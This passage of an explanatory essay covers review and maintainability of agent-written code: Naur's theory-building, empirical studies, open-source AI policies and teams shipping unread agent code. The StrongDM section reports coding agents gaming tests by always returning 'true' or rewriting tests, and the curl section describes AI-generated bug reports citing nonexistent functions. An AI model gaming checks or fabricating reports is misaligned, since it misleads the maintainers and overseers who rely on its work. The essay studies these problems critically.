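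Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look when somebody approves many changes in a row. The second look takes little effort, but rotation has a drawback, because a reviewer who is new to billing is unlikely to ask about the number 99,999.

A reviewer's approval is useful only if the same reviewer would have rejected a bad change. Companies can measure this by planting bugs, much as airports test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build a set of their own past bugs to test review agents, and the same bugs could test people. A company might slip 20 of them into ordinary pull requests over a few months, and remove any that reviewers approve before the code reaches production. If the reviewers catch 14, their approval is a useful check, though with so few bugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 50%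 to 85%. If they catch two, their approval is weak evidence that a change is good.

The company could then run its review agent on the same 20 changes. The case for letting the agent replace human reviewers is stronger in the areas where it does better than they do. The company could spend its 40 hours on the areas where people do better, perhaps including rules that nobody has written down.

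## Whether agent-written software stays maintainable

Software often stays in use after the people who know such unwritten rules have retired or changed jobs. It is sustainable if people or tools can keep correcting, extending and explaining it for years with a manageable amount of work. For a system that runs for decades, that work can easily exceed the work of building it. Suppose a billing service takes 1,000 hours to build and 200 hours a year to maintain. If an agent halves the building time but makes maintenance take 50% longer, the extra maintenance uses up the 500 hours saved in five years. If maintenance takes only 5% longer, this takes 50 years.

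Technical debt is future work created by code that works now but is hard to understand or change. For example, if an agent copies the meter calculation into three places, anyone who changes the calculation later must find and update all three.

### What the builders know

The computer scientist Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world, and that code and documentation are secondary. People with this understanding, which Naur called a theory, can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how a new demand fits the existing design. In the billing example, they know why the program adds 100,000 and why a replaced meter needs a different rule.

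Naur's main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers set out to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the original programmers. In several major cases, they still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, instead of using features that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without their help, and after about ten years the additions had made the original structure useless.

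Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps running. The problem becomes apparent when the program needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur thought it impossible to rebuild that understanding from documentation alone, and preferred that a new team discard the code and start again. That would be risky for a power company, because the old code may be the only remaining record that meters roll over to zero.

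Four decades later, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applied Naur's idea to AI. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is the lack of any record of the software's goals, limits and reasons. Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, had taught a course in which one student team could no longer make simple changes by the eighth week. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

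One student team is weak evidence, but experienced programmers describe something similar. Willison, whom Storey quotes, reported "getting lost in my own projects" after leaving AI-written features unreviewed. Storey accepts that developers have always worked with software they only partly understood. But developers who write code by hand have to understand it at least partly. They can accept an agent's code without understanding it at all, so the debt can build up much faster.

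### Can an agent supply the missing understanding?

An agent can explain any file on request, which no documentation could do in 1985. Naur would have objected that nobody can reduce a programmer's theory of a program to rules, because it depends on recognizing similarities, as people do with faces and tunes. That was a strong objection to the rule-following programs of the time. It is much weaker against language models, which learn from examples, as do the programs that now recognize faces and tunes very well.

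Naur is still right that the theory is partly about the world outside the program, and that the code records only some of it. An agent could work out from the 100,000 that the meters have five digits. It could learn that the company will start installing six-digit meters next year, or that clerks have been correcting the bills for replaced meters by hand, only if somebody had written this down or the agent could ask. Otherwise it might make a plausible guess, as Replit's agent did about the rollback.

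*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) adds that ordinary technical debt is easier to live with because people remember long afterwards why a workaround exists, and that agents lack this memory. Many agents can now keep notes between sessions, which narrows this difference. Notes may not be enough, though, since the programmers who extended Naur's compiler had plenty of them and still missed parts of its design.

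Storey warns teams against letting AI write all their explanations, because a team can then seem to understand its software when nobody does. Some practitioners reply that a team can reconstruct the understanding it needs when the need arises, or that managers have always relied on work they don't understand in detail. That may be good enough for an online shop, but an electricity company may have to restore power while the agent is unreachable, so some of its staff need to know the system themselves.

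In an earlier blog post, Storey (2026) suggested that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release. At 30,000 lines a day, ten engineers could not read all the changes, let alone understand them. Recording why each change was made, Storey's other suggestion, takes far less work. A single comment that both rollovers and replacements make a reading drop would have helped the billing agent as much as its reviewer. The team should record the reason at the time of the change, because it may be impossible to recover later.

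### Strangers extending the code

The most direct way to test maintainability is to ask somebody else to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who extended them without AI. The researchers measured how long this took, how much of the code the tests ran, how productive the participants felt, and the code's score on CodeHealth, an automated measure that penalizes traits known to make code hard to follow.

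The new participants worked about equally fast on both kinds of code, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Some of that gap may exist because the researchers gave AI only to people who already liked working with it.

This is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't have to make code hard to maintain, but the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and covered only one later change to one application. It also can't detect cognitive debt, because the new participants in both groups didn't know the code, so whether the original author understood it made no difference to them.

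### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracks projects over several months, comparing 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It uses difference-in-differences, which estimates Cursor's effect by comparing the change in the adopters with the change in the other projects over the same period. If output had doubled in both groups, for example, the doubling would not count as an effect of Cursor.

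In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code without running it, rose by 30% on average and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

Much of this increase came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of each project, the effect on warnings vanished and the extra complexity fell to about 9%. So the code was only slightly more complex than comparable code, but there was a lot more of it to maintain. The study did not measure how useful the new features were, so we can't tell whether they were worth the extra maintenance.

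In their abstract, He et al. name warnings and complexity as major factors in the slowdown, but their estimates suggest that these explain only part of it. Complexity would have had to rise by around 300% to cancel the gain in speed. The researchers think it likely that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects kept a speed advantage in months when their developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings.

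Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not carry over to a bank. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it was.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Nearly all of these had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real repairs. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without knowing which changes were AI-written.

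The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore measured the models against that baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some did not really fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

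In both the test and Naur's story of the compiler, people who know a program judge proposals from an outsider who has read all the code. But the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR does not claim that the agents cannot pass review, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

Automated tests can also reject correct code, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that this may happen when tests are written for one particular repair. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid solution among them for only one problem.

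The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality. Current models would probably do better, since they can complete far longer tasks. A maintainer's verdict is also only a prediction of how hard the code will be to maintain, though maintainers are well placed to make one.

### What developers learn

Cognitive debt should show up in people more than in code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI help, then tested them on it. Anthropic, where both researchers work, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person most needs when an agent's code goes wrong. The AI group finished in around 23 minutes, about two minutes faster than the other group, but this difference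 was not statistically significant.

Participants who delegated the whole task to the AI worked somewhat faster but learned less. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the group without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them grasp the concepts.

According to smbadiwe's *AI Makes You Faster But Dumber*, the experiment had 52 participants, most of them junior. Someone who has worked on billing for ten years might lose nothing by delegating a routine fix, but junior engineers will have to take over when that person leaves. The experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up with practice. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

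### Who introduces more bugs?

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from the same Python projects and periods. They looked for later commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", and traced the repaired lines to their origin, much as the Vibe Security Radar does. They divided each project's use of agents into four periods. In all four, a smaller share of the agents' changes than of people's had introduced bugs, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and it was very small then too.

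The tracing method is unreliable, however. In an earlier evaluation that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and it flagged 67% of the changes that had. Errors like these make real differences look smaller. If 10% of people's changes and 20% of agents' changes introduced a bug, a method with that error rate would flag about 17% of the people's changes and 23% of the agents'. Agents would then appear to introduce bugs only about a third more often than people, instead of twice as often.

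The comparison also did not match the work by type. Projects used agents mostly for documentation, updates to outside libraries, and tests, which probably carry less risk than changes to a program's central logic. The data ended in November 2025, so bugs had at most about a year to appear. Microsoft's lock defect took more than three months to cause an outage, and a rollover fault could take decades.

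Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also summarize research that is less favorable to agents. One analysis of about 110,000 pull requests found that projects kept agents' code less often and rewrote it more, and another found more redundancy in it. Projects may rewrite the code more because it is poor or because rewriting has become easier.

### Why the results conflict

ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system. Of these five studies, only the experiment by Borg and colleagues measured this directly, by timing people as they made a change. The other four measured factors that may affect it.

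| Study | What it tested | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Strangers extending code written with or without AI | One later change | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | Warnings and complexity after adopting Cursor | Up to six months | Up 30% and 42% |
| METR | Maintainers' verdicts on agents' repairs | None, judged before merging | About half of those passing tests turned down |
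| Shen and Tamkin | Mostly junior developers' knowledge of a new library | One task of about 25 minutes | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Bugs traced to merged changes | Up to about a year | Agents similar or slightly better |

All five results could be true at once. A feature can be easy for a stranger to extend, enlarge a project that was already hard to maintain, and teach the person who requested it very little. The low bug rate is also compatible with METR's finding, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only merged changes, and reviewers may have rejected many of the bad ones.

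None of the studies covers critical infrastructure, and all used models that newer ones have since replaced. The results about code will probably improve with newer models, which can also clean up code that older models wrote. Storey also expects AI to be good at reducing technical debt. But better agents give people less reason to learn how a system works, and no agent can recover the reason for a decision if nobody recorded it. Loss of understanding is therefore probably the greater long-term risk, although the direct evidence so far consists of anecdotes and one short experiment.

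### What a multi-year study would have to measure

A convincing study would follow similar services within several companies for perhaps five years. The researchers would randomly assign some services to be maintained by people and the rest by agents under human review. They would record the full cost of each change, including staff time, agent fees and rework, as well as which failures reached production and how long they took to repair.

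They would also have to test the staff. Every six months, they could ask the engineers to predict what the system would do in unusual cases, such as when a customer's new meter replaces one that rolled over earlier the same month. They could also run repair drills with the agents switched off. Some engineers will leave during the five years, and measuring how long their successors take to start making changes safely would show whether the team had lost their understanding of the system.

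Agents will keep improving during the study, which could hide a decline in the code. If a new model works twice as fast, changes will take less time even while the software becomes harder to modify. To separate the two effects, the researchers could save a copy of every service each year and, at the end, have one agent carry out the same set of requests on every copy. If a request takes two hours on the first year's copy and six on the fifth year's, the code has become harder to change. Some of that increase would come from ordinary growth, so they would compare it with the increase in the services that people maintained.

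An operator could start on a small part of this now by picking 20 agent-written changes from six months ago and asking the engineers who approved them to explain, without consulting an agent, what each change does and why the system needed it.

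## Open-source projects that require a responsible human

An operator can question its own engineers about a change, but much of the code in its systems comes from people it doesn't employ. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and in much industrial equipment, includes changes from thousands of contributors. Curl, a small program for moving data over the internet, runs in phones, cars and bank servers. LLVM is a set of components for building compilers, and a fault in a compiler can cause faults in every program it compiles. Companies pay many of the kernel's developers, but an electricity company can't order the maintainers of any of these projects to review more carefully. European law puts only light duties on the organizations that support these projects.

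Maintainers used to have some protection because a stranger had to spend hours writing a patch (a proposed change) that a maintainer could read in half an hour. An agent can now write the patch in minutes. In a July 2026 message to the kernel's mailing list, the maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes called this imbalance "simply existential for open source" and expected newcomers to start with no trust.

### Curl's bug bounty

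In 2019 curl began paying people who reported security flaws, and it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, said that by mid-2025 about a fifth of the reports were AI slop, meaning plausible text that nobody had checked. One described a crash in curl's HTTP/3 code and included debugger output, but the function named in the report did not exist.

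Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team reviewed each report, spending half an hour to three hours each. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but that share then fell below 5%. If three people spend half an hour each on a report, the team spends ten hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real (1.5 ÷ 0.15), and 30 hours when 5% are. A false report takes almost no effort to send, and the bounty gave the sender a small chance of being paid.

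Stenberg first tried asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent slop. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Poliverso's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put the Onus on Humans for AI Tool Usage* also gives AI slop as the reason.

AI had also helped curl. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools. Curl's developers fixed about 50 bugs from it, though most were not vulnerabilities. By spring 2026 Stenberg was describing a large number of mostly good reports, many made with AI, that still took hours of his day. Removing the reward may have driven away careless reporters, or the models may have improved. Better reports did not solve the shortage of time for review, because a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false report.

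### What the projects require

| Project | AI-written contributions | How maintainers enforce the rule | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person reviews and signs them | They refuse patches without a sign-off | Adopted a written policy, then dropped its disclosure label |
| LLVM | Allowed if a person has read them and can answer questions | They label and set aside those that cost too much to review | Adopted its policy in January |
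| Zig | Banned, including in bug reports and comments | They close what they recognize | Explained the ban publicly as a way to develop contributors |
| Gentoo | Banned since 2024 | They rely mainly on contributors' honesty | Began moving contributions away from GitHub, partly because of pressure to use Copilot |

Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they wrote the change or have the right to submit it under the kernel's license. Linux adopted this in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that the kernel contained its code. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation, forbids agents from adding the line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

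The same document sets out a procedure for agents that look for bugs. The agent must try to write a reproducer, which triggers the bug on demand, and stop if the bug no longer looks real. It must then write a fix, test it, and state anything it could not test. It may never send the result itself. This procedure moves much of the checking from the maintainer to the submitter's agent, where it takes little effort. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it. A tested fix generally leaves a maintainer with less work than a bare report.

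LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to review it. A contribution must be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it, and maintainers can label a pull request "extractive" if it isn't. Agents may not post anything without a person's approval, and nobody may use AI on the easy issues that LLVM sets aside for beginners.

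Zig, a programming language with its own compiler, applies that concern for beginners to all its contributions. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation has explained that a newcomer's first change often takes the core team more time than it saves, but they review it because the newcomer may become a regular contributor. An agent's patch takes the same time to review but won't lead to a new regular contributor, so this reason for requiring a human applies even if the agent's code is perfect.

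The Linux kernel has a partial ban for the same reason. On August 3, 2026, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject patches to drivers/staging made with language models, except fixes for confirmed vulnerabilities. Drivers stay in that directory until they are good enough for the main kernel. According to the Russian report *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), he deliberately leaves simple jobs there so that people can learn on them, and could have automated them if clean code were the main goal. If Naur was right that a program depends on people who understand it, a project that gives all its simple jobs to agents may eventually have no maintainers who can review difficult changes.

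Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, gave different reasons for its ban: copyright, quality, and ethical concerns such as energy use. The ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, not the software it packages, so anyone who installs Gentoo still runs a Linux kernel that contains AI-written code.

Few of the most popular open-source projects ban AI contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found an AI policy in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI help, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. These figures conflict with the claim by Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions.

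### The label that Linux dropped

From the start, the Linux kernel's policy required patches made with AI help to carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. At the 2025 Maintainers Summit, the developer Sasha Levin offered to write down what the maintainers had agreed, without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, merged the policy on February 10, 2026, as the document's history log shows.

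In July the maintainer Christian Brauner objected that the attribution line gave software companies free advertising, and proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, passed the change on for discussion and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before applying patches. The shorter form briefly became the rule, and in October Levin proposed removing the requirement altogether.

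Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the label disclosing AI use. That was up from about 5% in an early count for Linux 7.2, but developers believed actual use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it.

If half the changes had really involved AI, 40% of all changes would have been AI-assisted but unlabelled, which is 44% of the unlabelled ones (40 ÷ 90). For a maintainer looking at an unlabelled patch, the chance that AI had helped would have fallen only from 50% to 44%.

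Even when a patch had the label, it wasn't very informative. Hildenbrand (2026), in a reply on the mailing list, complained that it didn't show how the contributor had used AI. The line was the same whether the contributor had asked a model to tidy a comment or to design a new feature. Konstantin Ryabitsev had shown that an agent could easily add a few words such as "design" or "tests", but this would not have helped with patches whose authors left the label out.

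Kroah-Hartman defended the Assisted-by label in July as a useful signal for how to review a patch, but by October he supported removing it. Torvalds went further and rejected any rule against using a particular tool, arguing that what matters is whether developers understand their code. The kernel's current policy has no Assisted-by section, but a more general page on generated content is unchanged, and maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the news site LWN that this information should now go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

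LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a serious defect. This is a real loss, because a cover letter isn't part of the permanent record attached to each change, and the Vibe Security Radar relied on credit lines to trace flaws back to agents. But counts based on a label that most users of AI left out would have been badly misleading.

LPAR's other objection is about copyright. The United States does not grant copyright in purely AI-generated text, so LPAR warns that unlabelled AI code could make the kernel's license unenforceable there. This seems overstated. The official guidance that LPAR quotes is about applying to register a copyright, and the kernel contains decades of code written by people. The old label would not have resolved the copyright question, since it didn't identify which lines a model had written.

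### How reviewers sort AI-written changes

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, is a survey of what reviewers want to see before they spend time on an AI-written change. Its 239 respondents, from 31 countries, are apparently the same people whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed about trust. The researchers had email addresses for 516 reviewers from projects that use agents and 3,357 developers from other established projects, and also advertised on LinkedIn. They received 261 responses and discarded 22, mostly for being incomplete. Even if every response came from the email lists, the response rate was under 7%, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond.

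About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Most set extra conditions before reviewing these. Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass first, 57% a clear description, and 42% evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% used the same criteria regardless of author. The most common reason for postponing a change was a vague description that looked AI-generated (65%), followed by a very large change or missing tests (51% each).

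If a newcomer seemed to have submitted an agent's work and moved on, 56% of respondents would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before reviewing it themselves. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Projects are apparently harsher, since a separate analysis of 281 AI policies found that aggressive closing was their most common countermeasure. The respondents may have wanted to sound generous, but a project that receives hundreds of poor submissions is also less able to be generous than a person answering a hypothetical question.

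Many respondents matched their effort in review to the contributor's. They explained and taught more when a contributor had clearly worked on a change. If the contributor seemed only to have typed a prompt, they checked whether the code was safe to merge and did little else. One complained of changes that save the author ten minutes but take an hour to review. Most of them didn't consider it unfair to be stricter with such work, provided the contributor had a way to put it right.

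The survey may have encouraged these answers by asking about "low-effort" submissions and stricter criteria. But respondents raised some of the same concerns when answering open questions, before they saw the detailed lists.

### Can a project enforce a ban?

The kernel maintainer Vlastimil Babka argued in July that projects can't enforce even a disclosure rule, because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. The same is true of a ban. Kroah-Hartman thinks AI-written patches are usually easy to recognize, but he can't know about the ones he missed, and he will miss more as models get better at imitating a project's style.

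A ban can save maintainers time even if it doesn't catch everyone. A maintainer who suspects that an agent wrote a 2,000-line change can close it without explaining what is wrong with each part. The ban's main drawback is that honest contributors obey it, including careful ones whose AI-assisted work would have been good. A project could lose them while people who lie about using AI keep contributing. It could also lose important repairs, such as the fix for a known vulnerability in software that a power company uses. Kroah-Hartman's exemption for confirmed vulnerabilities is a sensible response to this risk.

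### Does disclosure punish honest contributors?

Babka also argued that a disclosure rule penalizes those who follow it, so people will stop following it. The survey gives this some support. If all tests passed, 85% of respondents would probably accept a person's documentation update without further explanation, but only 67% would accept an AI's. These are routine changes, so risk alone hardly explains the gap, though the order and wording of the questions probably exaggerated it. But an AI label had no clear effect on acceptance in the experiment with 385 participants, so disclosure may lead to more questions than rejections.

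Pinchart (2026), in a reply to Babka, countered that concealment has a penalty too, because maintainers who discover it will trust the contributor less. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much trust the contributor has to lose. Suppose disclosure takes an extra hour of explanation per patch. If an established developer would need 50 hours to rebuild trust after getting caught, concealment saves time on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 2%. For a stranger who would lose only two hours' work, it saves time whenever that chance is below 50%. The penalty is therefore weakest for strangers, the contributors maintainers worry about most.

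### What a sign-off proves

A developer can add the kernel's sign-off with a two-character option when recording a change. The sign-off legally certifies where the code came from, but not that the developer understands it. The AI policy also requires someone to review the code, but maintainers can't see whether anyone did.

LLVM's requirement is easier to test, because a reviewer can ask the contributor why a change handles a case the way it does. In the survey, 82% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to feedback when judging a newcomer's AI-written change, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* argues that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change, but this is less true now that a contributor can paste the question into an agent and send back its answer. That answer may be correct and useful to the reviewer,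 but it doesn't show that anyone will understand the code when it fails years later.

"Full responsibility" also means less here than it might in a contract. The kernel's license disclaims any warranty, so it gives a bank whose servers crash no claim against the person who signed the patch. In practice, the contributor has to help fix the problem and may find it harder to get the next patch accepted. Those consequences matter far more to an engineer whose job depends on working with the kernel's maintainers than to somebody who sent one patch and left.

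As a further safeguard, a kernel maintainer who accepts a patch adds a second sign-off. The maintainer usually knows that part of the code and has a reputation to protect, so this sign-off is better evidence than a stranger's. But maintainers' time is limited, and the kernel project has begun using agents to help them. Posch reports that a bot called Sashiko now reviews patches, and that the developer Jakub Kicinski has arranged for several leading models to examine each patch, to filter out problems that a model has invented. If the agents catch the ordinary mistakes, a maintainer has more time to consider whether the change should be made at all and who will look after it.

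## Teams that ship code no human has read

A few software teams no longer require anyone to read a change before it ships. They argue that reading was always a poor way to find mistakes, and that people relied on it partly because better checks took too much work to build. Willison (2026) similarly wrote in August that looking over every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. Agents can now build and run better checks with little effort, so these teams work on the checks and leave the code to the agents.

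### A million lines at OpenAI

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started with an empty repository and a rule that people would write none of the code. Within five months Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written about a million lines in roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, according to Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026). The team, which had grown to seven, estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Agents do almost all the reviewing and often merge the changes themselves.

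The original team of three engineers could hardly have read all million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one reading would take more than 3,300 hours, and three engineers work about 2,600 hours in five months. Some of the lines were documentation, but the engineers would also have had to read code that the agents later replaced.

The engineers built a harness, meaning the tools, rules and documents that surround an agent. Each change gets its own running copy of the application, with its own logs and measurements. To fix a bug, Codex reproduces it, records a video of the failure, writes the fix, checks the fix by operating the application in a browser, and records a second video. Engineers can also set a target, such as a startup time under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether its change meets that target.

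Other checks protect the structure of the code. The team divided each area of the product into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies between layers in only one direction. Custom linters, programs that scan code for broken rules, block violations and give the agent instructions for fixing them. A similar rule at the electricity company could stop an agent from copying the meter calculation into three places, but it could not detect that the calculation was wrong for a meter that had rolled over.

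The engineers also found that an agent can't use what they had agreed in a chat or kept in their heads, so they moved their plans and decisions into the repository. They first tried a single long instruction manual, but it took up room the agent needed for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and a separate agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. Such an agent could have helped with Amazon's outdated wiki page. Storey also recommends that human teams write down their decisions, but this team had a stronger reason to do so because its agents could not work well otherwise.

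Codex also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning them up. Now agents scan for these patterns in the background and propose small fixes, most of which take less than a minute to review.

Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes this fast, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting delays too much work, though he accepts that the same policy would be irresponsible on a slower project. The policy is risky even on a fast project, because a defect like the one in Microsoft's gateways, which froze servers only under heavy load, could easily look like an unreliable test.

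### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's databases and servers. In July 2025, its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues started a team whose rules, stricter than OpenAI's, forbid people to write or review the code. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, places the team at the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, Dan Shapiro's term for teams in which nobody looks at the code.

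*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the agents took shortcuts at first. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true", and if the test is stored with the code, the agent can rewrite the test. In the billing example, an agent could pass the test for the replaced meter by returning 280 every time.

The team therefore replaced many tests with scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase so that an agent can't write code to fit them. Researchers hold back some data for the same reason when they train a model. Another model judges the results, and the team calculates what it calls satisfaction, the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

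The agents also built working imitations of six outside services that StrongDM's software depends on, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations without reaching the real services' usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. McCarthy writes that engineers had long wanted such copies but never asked for them, because they knew their managers would refuse to pay.

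Hidden scenarios fix a weakness in the billing example, where one agent wrote both the change and its test. A scenario where a meter goes from 99,800 to 80 would expose the fault without anybody reading the code. But somebody has to think of that scenario, and a satisfaction score could be high even if it is missing. If the team tried the new program on 1,000 ordinary monthly bills, about three would involve a rollover, so the score could be 99.7% while the program undercharged every customer whose meter rolled over. The model judging the bills might accept even those three, because a bill for 80 units is normal.

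The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models has room for improvement. At Haynes's rate of $100 an hour, the same money would buy ten hours of human review, enough for about 3,000 lines a day. An operator needs to know whether the agents' checks find more serious faults than those ten hours would, but McCarthy gives no failure rates.

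### What people still review at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Even an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, which would take 15 hours to read.

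These figures measure who writes the code, and people still review some of it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes what happens to changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session. Then several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate set of checks covers security, and unresolved findings from either the bug review or the security review block the merge. An automated classifier rates the change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Anthropic's staff use new features first, and the company then releases them gradually.

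The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. But some files always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the program that installs updates on users' machines, and the files that control the automated tests.

Anthropic has quickly relaxed its approach to human approval. When it introduced its review agents in March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team was merging low-risk changes without human approval, and in November Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, which lets customers' agents approve changes too. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

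But Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for other companies, reserves human review for "regulated and critical code". Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* likewise recommends that human experts look at security-sensitive code. Anthropic profits when customers hand more work to agents, so its advice to keep some human review carries some weight. Its position is closer to that of people who want humans to read some of the code than to McCarthy's.

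The Claude Code team reports good results so far. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversed changes would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), and users are affected by the total number of faults. Claude also improved during the year, so the review process may not account for all of the drop in the share. And a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a change with a fault like the one in the billing program would count as a success for years.

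The team is also giving up some shared understanding. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. O'Reilly quotes Anthropic as expecting engineers to understand every line their agents create, "for now". With 45 times as much code, it seems unlikely that many of them could.

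### When two reviewers miss the same defect

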